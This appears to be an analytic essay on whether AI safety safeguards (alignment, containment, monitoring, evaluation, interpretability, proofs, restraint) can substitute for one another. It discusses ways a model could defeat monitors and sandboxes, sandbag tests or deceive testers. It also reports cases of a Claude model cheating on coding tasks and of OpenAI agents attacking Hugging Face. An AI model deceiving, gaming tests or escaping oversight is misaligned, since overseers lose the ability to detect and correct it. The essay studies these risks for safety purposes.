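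Lyman's first objection is about concentration. When the building contributes less to safety, the fuel's risk achievement worth goes up. The fuel's division into particles partly answers this, because a few failed particles release only their own contents and do little harm, whereas a failed building may release a great deal at once. But this helps only if the particles don't fail together, and overheating could damage many of them at once.

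His second objection is about timing. The permit allows only construction, and the owner needs a separate operating license before it can load fuel, so the reactors can't release anything until the commission has reviewed the question again. But a containment building is much cheaper to add to a design than to a finished plant, so if the evidence for the fuel falls short after construction, the owner and the commission will both have strong reasons to accept it anyway. In 2003 the commissioners wanted performance standards before they would agree to the substitution in principle. The 2026 dispute is over whether a particular substitute has met those standards, and when it must.

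### Many imperfect methods

Some AI safety researchers apply the engineers' argument to AI, objecting to the assumption that alignment must have a single solution and that disaster is certain without it. Engineers give a bridge safety margins and extra supports so that it stands when some of them fail; they don't try to make it indestructible. People who protect computer networks work the same way, even against intelligent opponents, because provably secure systems are extremely expensive at best.

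On this view a developer should combine methods of three kinds: alignment, which makes a system less inclined to do harm; constraint, which limits how capable it is, for example by restricting its memory or computing power; and containment, which stops it from doing harm if it tries. If each of *N* methods fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently, they all fail together with probability *pᴺ*. Six methods that each fail 30 percent of the time would all fail about once in 1,400 times. (It is easy to write the formula the wrong way round. The expression (1 − *p*)ᴺ gives the chance that every method works, which here is only 12 percent.)

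The argument also has support beyond the formula. A method that fails in known circumstances is still useful if another method keeps the system out of those circumstances. The system may also lack information about which defenses it faces, and would have difficulty getting it without setting off an alarm. These are reasons to think that the methods' failures won't completely coincide, although they don't establish that the failures are independent.

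Constraint is harder to replace than the other methods, however, because a less capable system is worse at defeating every other safeguard. Suppose that constraint is one of the six methods and that without it each of the other five fails 60 percent of the time instead of 30. The chance that they all fail is then 0.6⁵, or about 1 in 13, which is about 107 times the chance of failure with constraint in place. Dropping a method that had no effect on the rest would make failure only about 3 times as likely. Layers of protection analysis lets a designer trade one barrier for another because it gives each a fixed value, but that assumption fails when one safeguard changes the failure rates of all the others.

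In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman turned the general argument into a plan. He compares developers to a child with poor aim at a bowling alley, where bumpers along the gutters keep the ball on course. Bowman thinks developers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough, in the time they have, to know in advance that a training method will work, so they should concentrate on catching and correcting misalignment.

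Under this plan, a developer trains a model with the usual methods and audits it several times along the way, using many techniques in parallel. These include studying the model's internal computations and trying to provoke bad behavior. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds training as far as needed, and tries again. Monitoring after release may catch problems the audits missed. Bowman says no single technique will be robust enough to rely on, but he expects that about half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in systems of roughly human-expert ability.

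Some evidence supported this. Audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on coding tasks, and its developers partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training. In a separate trial, several independent techniques each revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioral tests hadn't readily shown. Bowman, writing before the incidents of 2026, also said that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment up to then.

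The bumpers replace a theory good enough to predict whether training will succeed, but not detection, which is the whole purpose of the plan.

Nor do they replace decent training, as some simple arithmetic shows. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and let *q* be the chance that a misaligned one gets past all the bumpers. Assume that aligned models always pass and that the developer keeps trying until a model does. The odds that the model it ends up with is misaligned are then

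(1 − *a*) / *a* × *q*.

If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model and the bumpers miss 1 misaligned model in 100, the final model is misaligned about 1 percent of the time. If only 1 attempt in 20 succeeds, the same bumpers leave a 16 percent chance, because the developer runs the loop about seventeen times on average and each run is another chance for a misaligned model to pass. To get back to 1 percent, the bumpers' miss rate would have to be 19 times lower. Better detection can therefore make up for worse training, but the improvement needed grows steeply as training gets worse.

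This calculation optimistically treats *q* as fixed. In an essay for Anthropic, Bowman warns that every pass through the loop selects slightly for models that evade the bumpers. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent bumpers might plausibly run the loop thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three, a handful of passes could cause a failure. He also expects the plan to weaken once systems reason much better than people do, since they might find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then developers will have automated researchers to help, but this new substitute won't be available until the earlier ones have worked.

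### Several arguments for one conclusion

If safeguards can replace one another, a developer should be able to argue for the same conclusion in more than one way. Early work on safety cases tried to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

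- Inability: the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: it might be capable, but measures around it would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it wouldn't.
- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Each argument relies mainly on different safeguards. Control rests on monitoring and containment, for example, and trustworthiness on alignment training. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely more on the later arguments as systems became more capable. A company that can no longer truthfully claim inability can turn to the other arguments, but showing that a system is trustworthy is much harder than showing that it fails a capability test. All four arguments also need some form of evaluation, to show what the system can do, how well the measures around it hold, how it behaves,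 or whether the advisers deserve trust.

In the same year, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a harder situation, in which a hypothetical developer wants to release a model that may be able to cause a catastrophe and may also be able to deceive its testers. The first sketch relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The second relies on control, and the third on showing that training gave the model no incentive to sabotage.

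The first sketch shows how much work such an argument takes. The developer identifies internal patterns, called features, that are active when a model is being deceptive or planning harm. It monitors these features while the model is in use, ends any session in which the most worrying ones appear, and goes back to a weaker model if that happens more than a handful of times. It tests this procedure on three models that researchers have deliberately made malicious. It never uses the features in training, because a model trained to suppress them might learn to hide its intentions from the monitor.

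The three sketches are presented as alternatives, but all assume that the developer has made a serious effort to bring out the model's full capabilities in tests, that it hasn't trained the model against the measurements it will later rely on, and that a filter checks the model's outputs. These precautions may therefore be indispensable. The evidence is limited, though, since there are only three sketches and Anthropic judged that none of them fully succeeded. Anthropic also expected a real safety case to mix the approaches. If each approach is too weak alone but a mixture would pass, they may be complements rather than substitutes.

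Developers still had no settled way to make such arguments in 2026. OpenAI's September 29 guidelines on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The three parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. One rule is that the software that scores a model's work shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide things from the monitors that read this reasoning. Anthropic's sketch kept its features out of training for the same reason. In both cases the developer has to give up a training signal, leaving one safeguard weaker than it could be,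 to keep another working.

### Different layers at different stages

Seven weeks later, in the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI gave a fuller account of how it combines safeguards in practice. The company says it uses several layers of protection to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert someone who can step in. It relies on each layer more at some stages than at others.

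| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | A sandbox with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Internal systems and more of the internet | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Release to customers | Whatever the product and its users allow | Increasingly, alignment and system-level controls |

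A model in training may not yet behave as its developers intend, so in the first row OpenAI doesn't fully rely on alignment and restricts what the model can access. Each workload runs in a sandbox with few privileges, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, on a network cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model is in use, the same restrictions would make it much less helpful, so the company loosens them and relies more on alignment. The second row's account of internal use comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. The report mentions access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

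This is the kind of substitution that layers of protection analysis describes. Stronger containment makes up for uncertain alignment during training, and containment can be weaker later because alignment has been better tested. A leading developer says it runs its systems this way, which is better evidence than a purely theoretical argument.

But it is weaker evidence than the chemical plant's calculation. OpenAI says that at each stage it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions with oversight from a board committee. A chemical company, however, would have to put a number on each barrier and on the limit, so others could check the multiplication. Without such numbers, outsiders can see that one layer has replaced another but not whether the new layer is as strong.

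At least one of the company's measures fits the conditions for counting a barrier fairly well. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Because it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models and doesn't depend on each research project to build its own off switch, it is more independent of failures inside a project. A drill can also test whether the models stop within 35 seconds. However, a person or an automated system must still notice the problem and give the order.

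OpenAI seems less willing to give up monitoring than any other layer. After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses in which they have tools. This depends on what the post calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. If future models write down less, the company will need another way to detect such plans or will have to rely more on the remaining layers.

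## The case that one safeguard is indispensable

OpenAI retains monitoring because of how its current models behave. People who call a safeguard indispensable usually make a stronger claim. Some of their arguments, if sound, show that no substitute is possible, but others show only that nobody has a good one yet.

Researchers have made serious claims of this kind for at least five safeguards: evaluation, alignment training, interpretability, mathematical proof and restraint.

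### Evaluation

The case for evaluation is that it triggers other safeguards. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, quote Anthropic's March 2025 policy: "A Capability Threshold tells us when we need to upgrade our protections".

If the test misses a dangerous model, the stricter safeguards never come into play. Suppose a company has strict safeguards that cut the chance of disaster from a dangerous model from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, but applies them only to models that a test flags. If the test misses 1 dangerous model in 10, the chance of disaster from a dangerous model is

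0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 92. Nearly all of that comes from the models the test missed. Even if the strict safeguards were perfect, the chance would only fall to 1 in 100.

Collman and colleagues, in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give reasons to expect tests to miss some of a model's capabilities. A test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may get more out of it later, for instance by training it further. A capable model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They complain that the companies' safety policies hardly allow for such errors.

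But these criticisms also weaken the claim that evaluation is indispensable, because they are reasons to stop making everything else depend on it. If the company in the example applied its strict safeguards to every model, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000 even if it tested none of them. OpenAI has done something like this. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for its user, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

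OpenAI did test both models, though. Normally a company adds these safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerous, but OpenAI added them because its tests couldn't rule out danger. To do without capability tests altogether, it would have to treat every new model as "Critical", its top tier, at which its policy called for halting development until the safeguards were good enough. A company can therefore assume the worst instead of testing capabilities only while it has safeguards that could handle a model that dangerous.

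To apply safeguards as a precaution, a company also has to know which danger to assume. OpenAI already had risk categories for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's 2025 policy recognized highly persuasive models as a possible danger but left them out of its commitments because the company didn't understand them well enough. The policy therefore set no threshold for such models and specified no precautionary safeguards for them.

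Testing safeguards is harder to replace than testing what a model can do. Assuming the worst about a monitor means assuming that it catches nothing, and a developer who assumes this about every safeguard has nothing left to rely on. Engineers give a barrier in a chemical plant no credit unless the company can show that it works, and AI developers need some equivalent if they are to choose a combination of safeguards in advance. Checking the safeguards therefore looks indispensable. Testing is only the current way to do this, and advocates of mathematical proof hope to use proofs instead.

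### Alignment training

The argument for alignment training comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and others at the institute. It concerns superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. They argue that every other safeguard is an obstacle built by people, and that a system able to outthink people will find a way past it. Collman and colleagues make a similar point about anything under strong pressure to find gaps. Defenders who cover 99 percent of the ways in may still stop only 1 percent of attacks.

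Michael Dickens, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, describes how a superintelligence might get past a cautious developer who first runs it only in a sandbox with strong security. The system could find a vulnerability that no human expert knew of, talk someone into letting it out, or behave well until the developer is satisfied and releases it. Yudkowsky argues that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", since nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

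If each outside barrier almost always fails against a superintelligence, combining several adds little protection. The risk is *m* × *b*, where *m* is the chance that the system is misaligned and *b* is the chance that it gets past every outside barrier if it tries. Suppose there are ten barriers that fail independently, each 99 percent of the time. Then *b* is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs *m* to be below about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 1,000 if there were no barriers, so almost all of the safety has to come from alignment.

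This argument comes closer than the others to showing that no substitute is possible, because it applies to barriers nobody has invented yet as well as to existing ones. But it assumes that *b* is close to 1, which depends on how far the system's abilities exceed those of the people and tools guarding it. A developer can keep that gap smaller by limiting what the system can do. Sam Bowman's bumpers, for example, are meant for systems of roughly human-expert ability, where *b* might be quite small. If both he and Yudkowsky are right, alignment becomes indispensable somewhere above that level, but nobody knows where.

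A second way to keep the gap small is to use other AI systems for defense. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six thoughts on AI safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares such a system to Kim Jong Un, who has nuclear weapons and whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Barak wants developers always to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation, partly so that they can deal with such a system. But if AI systems do the guarding, most of them have to be on our side, so the field would still need alignment even if it could do without it in any single system.

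MIRI wants governments to acquire the ability to halt dangerous AI development, and then to halt it, rather than have companies do more alignment training and carry on. Collman and colleagues write that, given how little the field understands, if anyone builds a superintelligence "the most likely outcome is disaster". MIRI believes that no feasible arrangement that includes a superintelligence meets the limit in the test for indispensability. Alignment training is then indispensable only in the trivial sense that everything is, and MIRI relies on restraint instead.

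The argument also covers only one path to harm. It doesn't apply to a thief who copies the weights and trains the alignment away, which only security can prevent. It also implies only that the system must be aligned, by whatever method. Training is currently the only method developers have for large models, but the argument doesn't rule out others.

### Interpretability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He explains that developers set the conditions under which a model is trained but don't design the mechanisms that result, so nobody can say precisely why a model makes the choices it does. Testers can learn a good deal about most faults by watching what the model does. Deception is harder to detect this way, because a deceptive model behaves well when it is being watched. Amodei compares testing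 for it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He expected AI systems to become central to the economy and to national security within a few years, and thought it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. A developer would scan the model, adjust its training, and scan it again. Researchers had made some progress toward this when he wrote. They had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though he suspected that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. They had also traced a few circuits, which are the steps by which one feature activates another. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital"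 activates "Austin".

Anthropic also tested interpretability tools in an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and other teams tried to identify it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of the tools. This is evidence that the tools help, but not that the teams needed them.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computations (Nanda, 2025, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*). He wrote the essay partly in reply to Amodei, then added a note conceding that Amodei never explicitly calls interpretability the only path. Amodei writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing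 matter", since every advance makes it a little easier to find problems.

Nanda now thinks interpretability also falls short of the standard that the argument applies to behavioral tests. A network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap, and the tools for separating them make errors. It is even harder to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because researchers have to know that they haven't overlooked one. It isn't clear whether that would require understanding 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent. One researcher who replied to the essay estimated that existing explanations of tiny parts of a model account for no more than 20 to 50 percent of even those parts.

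There are also several other ways to look for deception. Nanda suggests these:

- Monitor the model's chain of thought.
- Edit the chain of thought so that the model believes it has already concluded that nobody is testing it.
- Question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their answers.
- Set up a tempting opportunity to misbehave and see whether the model takes it.

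These methods may work less well in practice than they do in research. Another reply to the essay points out that the models in such studies have had little training in how to talk about themselves, while companies work hard to make their commercial models seem friendly. A commercial model may therefore have learned to say nice things regardless of what is going on inside it. That is a good reason to examine its internals as well. Nanda agrees that interpretability is worth having as another source of evidence, since its errors differ from those of the other methods.

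Barak denies that interpretability is necessary. He argues that people already control corporations and complicated software without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He also suspects that the real workings of a model are messy, so a description simple enough for people to follow will sometimes be wrong about what the model does, and for safety he prefers reliability to interpretability. He still thinks interpretability is useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception, and he allows that he may be wrong about all of this. His comparison with corporations is the weakest part of his case. Corporations consist of people, whose motives other people understand fairly well, and a court can make them hand over their records. Interpretability is meant to give similar access to what happens inside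 a model.

Since then, Nanda's own team has moved away from the kind of interpretability that a claim of indispensability would need. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now works on narrower problems where it can check whether a method helps. One reason was Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, in which the simple method of adjusting the model's internal activations worked better than more complex ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that covers AI risk, Nanda praised probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

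The case for interpretability concerns one harm path, in which a model deceives its testers, and on that path today's models have other weaknesses that testers can exploit. It is harder to say what would replace interpretability against a superintelligence. Nanda doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable there without a breakthrough. He sees three options: not building such a system, getting weaker AI systems to find better methods first, or going ahead without reliable safeguards. If he is right, it is hard to call interpretability indispensable for superintelligence, because having it wouldn't be enough to pass the test.

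### Mathematical proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people. They call this the "only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Their plan does not require anyone to understand the AI. People write rules in a formal language for what the system must never do. Before it acts, the system has to supply a proof that the action follows those rules. A small, simple program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is routine, so a weak program that people trust could supervise a much stronger AI that they don't. This would answer Yudkowsky's objection to outside barriers, at least in theory, because even a very intelligent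 system cannot prove something false.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm the network had learned and rewrote it as an ordinary computer program. A verification tool then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. Testing could not show this, because testers can try only finitely many sums.

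The "only path" claim depends largely on the word "guarantees". If the limit on risk is zero, only a proof could meet it, and the claim is close to true by definition. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a developer might meet it with several imperfect safeguards, as a chemical company does. Tegmark seems to accept a weaker standard in his talk. He would outlaw AGI without provable safety bounds or "at least" quantitative ones, and he compares this to the rules for selling drugs. Drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from proofs of safety.

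Tegmark and Omohundro make a better argument when they distinguish a world that happens to be safe from one where people can be highly confident of safety beforehand. A developer could avoid disaster by luck and never know it. But confidence also comes in degrees, and proof is only one source of it.

The main objection is that a proof covers only what its model of the world includes. For example, a proof that no program inside a sandbox can change memory outside it assumes that memory chips keep what the software stores in them. In some chips, repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in the neighboring row, and attackers have used this to take over computers without breaking any rule that the software enforces. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to a sandbox running on those chips.

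Engineers can add the missing fact to their model of a sandbox, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that they can't do the same for most of the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, makes the same point about proposals that would require detailed proofs about biology. The speaker compares one of them to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists don't know what around 40 percent of human RNA does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that even a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

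A defender of the plan, evidently Omohundro, answers part of this in the discussion under Dickson's essay. He writes that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because developers can design their systems from the start so that verification is possible. This answers objections from computing theory well. For example, Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A developer who chooses the cases may never encounter the hard ones. But designing software this way doesn't close the gaps in biology, because the human body wasn't designed to be verifiable.

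Strict definitions can also rule out too much. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. The paper proves that no system can be all three. Because the proof depends on "never" and "always", it doesn't apply directly to a developer who accepts a small chance of error, as every engineer working to a numerical limit does.

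Proof therefore looks dispensable wherever the limit is above zero, and unavailable for most of the harms people worry about. It is still useful for small parts of an arrangement, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk supports using AI to write such verified software but warns that it is "not actually a substitute" for working on AI safety.

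### Restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, has set out the case for restraint most carefully. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* he names three "security factors" on which a civilization's ability to develop AI safely depends:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
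- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety progress takes time, and people fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. If opponents of restraint admit that this could happen, he writes, then "our plan is to die" in those cases.

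On this argument, restraint is needed when safety work takes longer than the time until someone builds the next system, for example if making that system safe takes 18 months and someone will build it in 12. The natural substitute is faster safety work, which could also close the gap. Carlsmith puts a lot of hope in AI systems that do alignment research, but the same systems speed up everything else, including the work of building the next system.

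| | Safety work takes | Next system arrives in | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| AI doubles the speed of safety work only | 9 months | 12 months | None |
| AI doubles the speed of both | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| AI doubles the speed of both, and developers wait 3 months | 9 months | 9 months | None |

In the third row, people speed up safety work as much as in the second but still run short of time. Doubling the speed of both safety work and capability research is realistic. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. To do without restraint, developers would have to direct AI help mainly toward safety, but choosing to withhold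 that help from capability research would itself be a form of restraint.

Dickens argues that restraint matters even if alignment is easy. Some researchers at Anthropic think alignment may turn out to be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, which people managed. But Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and the first steam-powered vehicle didn't follow until 1769. Its builder left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. A developer could likewise align one model, scale up, and find that the new model has a problem the old one never had. Or the developer might know exactly how to align a superintelligence but skip the work because a competitor was close behind. It would then lack only time, which no technical safeguard can provide.

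Readers of Dickens's essay objected that AI companies train many smaller versions of a system before the large one, rather than leaping from pumps to vehicles. They argued that companies therefore get many tries, and that a method that has worked through several increases in scale will probably work for the next one. I think this is right about most steps, but it doesn't settle what happens at the step where a failure first becomes irreversible.

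One developer's restraint doesn't make its competitors' systems less dangerous, so only collective restraint could be indispensable for preventing harm from those systems. A developer with a lead can use it to work on safety, but Carlsmith points out that it then has only as much time as the lead provides.

Whether competitors will slow down together depends on what each expects of the other. In Carlsmith's example, one country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the country expects its rival to rush, it can lower the risk from 60 to 50 percent by getting there first, but if it expects the rival to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Two countries that reason this way could end up both rushing or both waiting, so a credible sign that one of them will wait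 may be very valuable.

He also thinks restraint can do harm. International limits may concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and a clumsy attempt may provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for a slowdown, because the time gained is worth little if nobody uses it.

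### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its call to slow down

Anthropic once formally committed to pausing development if a model required stricter safeguards than the company could put in place, until it could do so. Collman and colleagues noticed that a revision of this commitment removed a promise to plan the company's finances so that it could afford such a pause. Later, in February 2026, the company dropped the pledge itself, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

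This is the first half of Carlsmith's example, in which a country that expects its rival to rush does better to get there first. The reasoning can be sound for a company that is safer than its competitors. But every company has a commercial reason to believe it is the safer one, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses. Anthropic's argument shows at most that a pause by one company may not reduce total risk, and it isn't evidence that the industry can do without restraint.

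Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry can't, for two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

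He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

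Amodei writes that a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now allow real progress. If he is right, the value of slowing down depends on when it happens, and a slowdown that came too early would have been wasted.

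By November Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, without waiting for anyone else to slow down. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. The Straits Times adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the company's own figures, and a count of issues doesn't show how serious they were, but they suggest that a developer can use extra time for safety work.

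Anthropic also said it would not use a model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

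Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. The voluntary measure's 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The legal proposal's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which might be nearly enough. Both totals are upper limits, since a company can keep improving its models with the previous generation while it waits.

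In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong.

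Restraint of this kind can't work alone, because a company that will stop only if the evidence is bad enough has to collect the evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's September proposals included checkpoints where a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further. If the tests behind that evidence fail to detect that a model is dangerous, the model will pass the checkpoint. A company could avoid relying on tests by stopping unconditionally, but then it would not be building the system.

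## The case that several safeguards are each indispensable

If many safeguards depend on one another as restraint and evaluation do, several may be indispensable. Development economists have a similar theory, which supports the opposite conclusion from Gerschenkron's.

### Kremer's O-ring theory

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed and let hot gas leak through a joint. Almost everything else on the shuttle had worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seals. He wanted to explain why rich countries make more complicated products than poor ones and have much more productive workers. In his model, workers have to do many tasks well to make something valuable, because one bad mistake can destroy the value of the rest of the work.

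Let *qᵢ* be the share of the product's value that is left after a worker does task *i*, from 0 (ruined) to 1 (perfect). If the amount of capital stays fixed, the output from *n* tasks is

*B* × *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*,

where *B* is the output when every worker does a perfect job. Five tasks at 0.9 each give 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent of what is possible. Hiring more workers of the same quality doesn't help, because Kremer assumes that several less skilled workers can't do the job of one highly skilled one. Two mediocre surgeons don't add up to a good one.

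Capability thresholds have a similar structure. A threshold protects people only if tests reveal the dangerous ability, testers report it, managers act on the report, engineers build the stricter safeguards in time, and those safeguards work. If each step independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to just 66 percent.

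Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality is less secure within a single step, though. If a second team runs its own tests and makes its mistakes independently of the first, at least one of them finds the dangerous ability 99 percent of the time, even though neither team has improved. More testing still cannot make up for a failure at another step, such as managers ignoring the results.

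Kremer's formula also suggests a way to tell complements from substitutes. The five tasks are complements, because improving one adds more to output when the others are done well. Raising one task from 0.9 to 1 adds about 7 percentage points when the other four are at 0.9, but less than 1 point when they are at 0.5. Barriers on a single harm path are substitutes, so improving one helps less when the others are reliable. Cutting one barrier's failure rate from 20 to 10 percent lowers the chance of harm by 5 points if the only other barrier fails half the time, but by 0.1 points if the other fails 1 time in 100.

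A developer with one bad step in an otherwise good procedure should therefore fix that step, while a developer that does everything badly gains little from any single improvement. Kremer similarly concluded that workers have less reason to acquire skills if they expect unskilled colleagues, so two countries that start out identical can end up with very different levels of skill. Likewise, testers have less reason to get better at testing if they expect managers to ignore them.

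### Investments that pay only together

The "big push" argument, which Hirschman criticized, is about whether to invest at all. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who introduced it in 1943, imagined a poor country that puts thousands of unemployed workers into one large shoe factory. The workers spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory fails for lack of customers. If the country opens many factories at once, each making something different, the workers buy one another's products and all the factories may survive.

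An alarm and a team that can respond to it are a similar pair. Suppose each costs $10 million, and together they prevent $30 million of damage. Neither prevents any damage alone, so a manager who considers them separately rejects both, although the pair is worth $10 million more than it costs. A single company can easily solve this problem by approving both, but it is much harder to solve when the two investments belong to different companies.

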